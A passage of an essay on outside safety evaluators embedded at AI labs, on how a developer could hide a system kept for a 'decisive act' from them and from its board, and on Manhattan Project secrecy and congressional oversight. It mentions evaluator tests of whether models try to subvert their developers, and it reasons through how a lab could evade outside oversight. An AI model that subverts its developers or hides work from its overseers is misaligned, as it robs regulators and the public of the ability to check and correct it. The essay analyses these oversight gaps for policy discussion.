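| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and employees | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
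| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | No results about internal-only models; OpenAI may request other redactions |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access in the pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (late November 2026), but concluded that the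 program did not meet Altman's September pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

How safely employees can talk to outsiders is also in dispute. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

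If Anthropic keeps to its terms, hiding a new system there would be quite hard, because the leader would have to hide it from six people with wide access and from every employee who might mention it to them. Hiding it under OpenAI's terms would be easier. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so a smaller secret run would be outside its first assessment. A system kept for a decisive act would be internal-only, and Transluce may not publish results about such systems. But Transluce would give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a plan that depended on the board not knowing would be at some risk.

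Even with excellent access, testers might not learn what the developers intend to do with a model. Apollo's four questions are about whether models try to subvert their developers and whether anyone would notice, so a model that faithfully helped its developers prepare an attack could pass all of these tests.

The agreements might still give rivals a new indicator. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. If an evaluator that had worked freely for a year suddenly lost access to one building, or stopped publishing, rivals would want to know why. A leader could avoid this by never granting much access, which is another reason the weak early terms matter.

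Evaluators also add to the number of people who know a company's secrets. Six evaluators over two years add 12 person-years, which at the Los Alamos rate gives about a 1% chance that one of them is a spy, although a foreign service would probably consider them unusually good targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public computer systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

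All of this testing is voluntary. A company can end its agreement, and a government that took over a project could exclude the evaluators on national security grounds.

### Who would have to agree

In 1943, Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about the huge plant at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him that it was part of an important secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. He became president on April 12, 1945, and got his first full briefing about the atomic bomb on April 25, fifteen weeks before Hiroshima. By then the project had spent most of its $2 billion, and few of the officials advising him doubted that the United States would use the bomb if it worked.

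Officials hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress in broad military appropriations, and in early 1944 Stimson told a few House leaders enough to get the next budget through without questions. Kokotajlo thinks the project's leaders kept Congress uninformed partly because they feared it would cut off the funding.

In June 1945, before the atomic bomb was used, a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to drop it on Japan without warning. They proposed first showing it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report argued that a country which had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it would have trouble persuading others to trust its proposals for controlling it. Four leading physicists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer, answered that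 they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They may have been right, but the public could not hear either argument because both documents were secret.

In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% of Americans supported the atomic bombing of Japan. A defender of secrecy can cite this as public approval after the fact, but the respondents were citizens of the winning country. People in countries disarmed by a decisive act would presumably answer differently, and no one would have asked them beforehand.

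An American president must normally report covert actions to the intelligence committees of Congress, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight congressional leaders. Telling those eight would add little risk of a leak. At the rate of spying seen at Los Alamos, the chance that a group would include a spy over two years is less than 2% for eight people and about 66% for all 535 members of Congress. But eight leaders sworn to silence can't hold hearings, consult their own experts or vote on behalf of the others. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, but a decisive act might be over by then. If a company acted without its government's knowledge, the eight leaders wouldn't be told either.

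In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. The agreement didn't bind Congress, most of which had never heard of it. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Leading senators were furious when they learned of the British veto in 1947, and Britain gave it up in January 1948.

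Allies who learned of a decisive act only afterwards would have had no say over a risk they shared, since a rival might retaliate against American bases or data centers on their soil. Allies have sometimes been able to punish this kind of secrecy. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt without telling President Eisenhower, who forced Britain to withdraw by putting pressure on its currency. No ally would have such power over a leader whose decisive act had worked.
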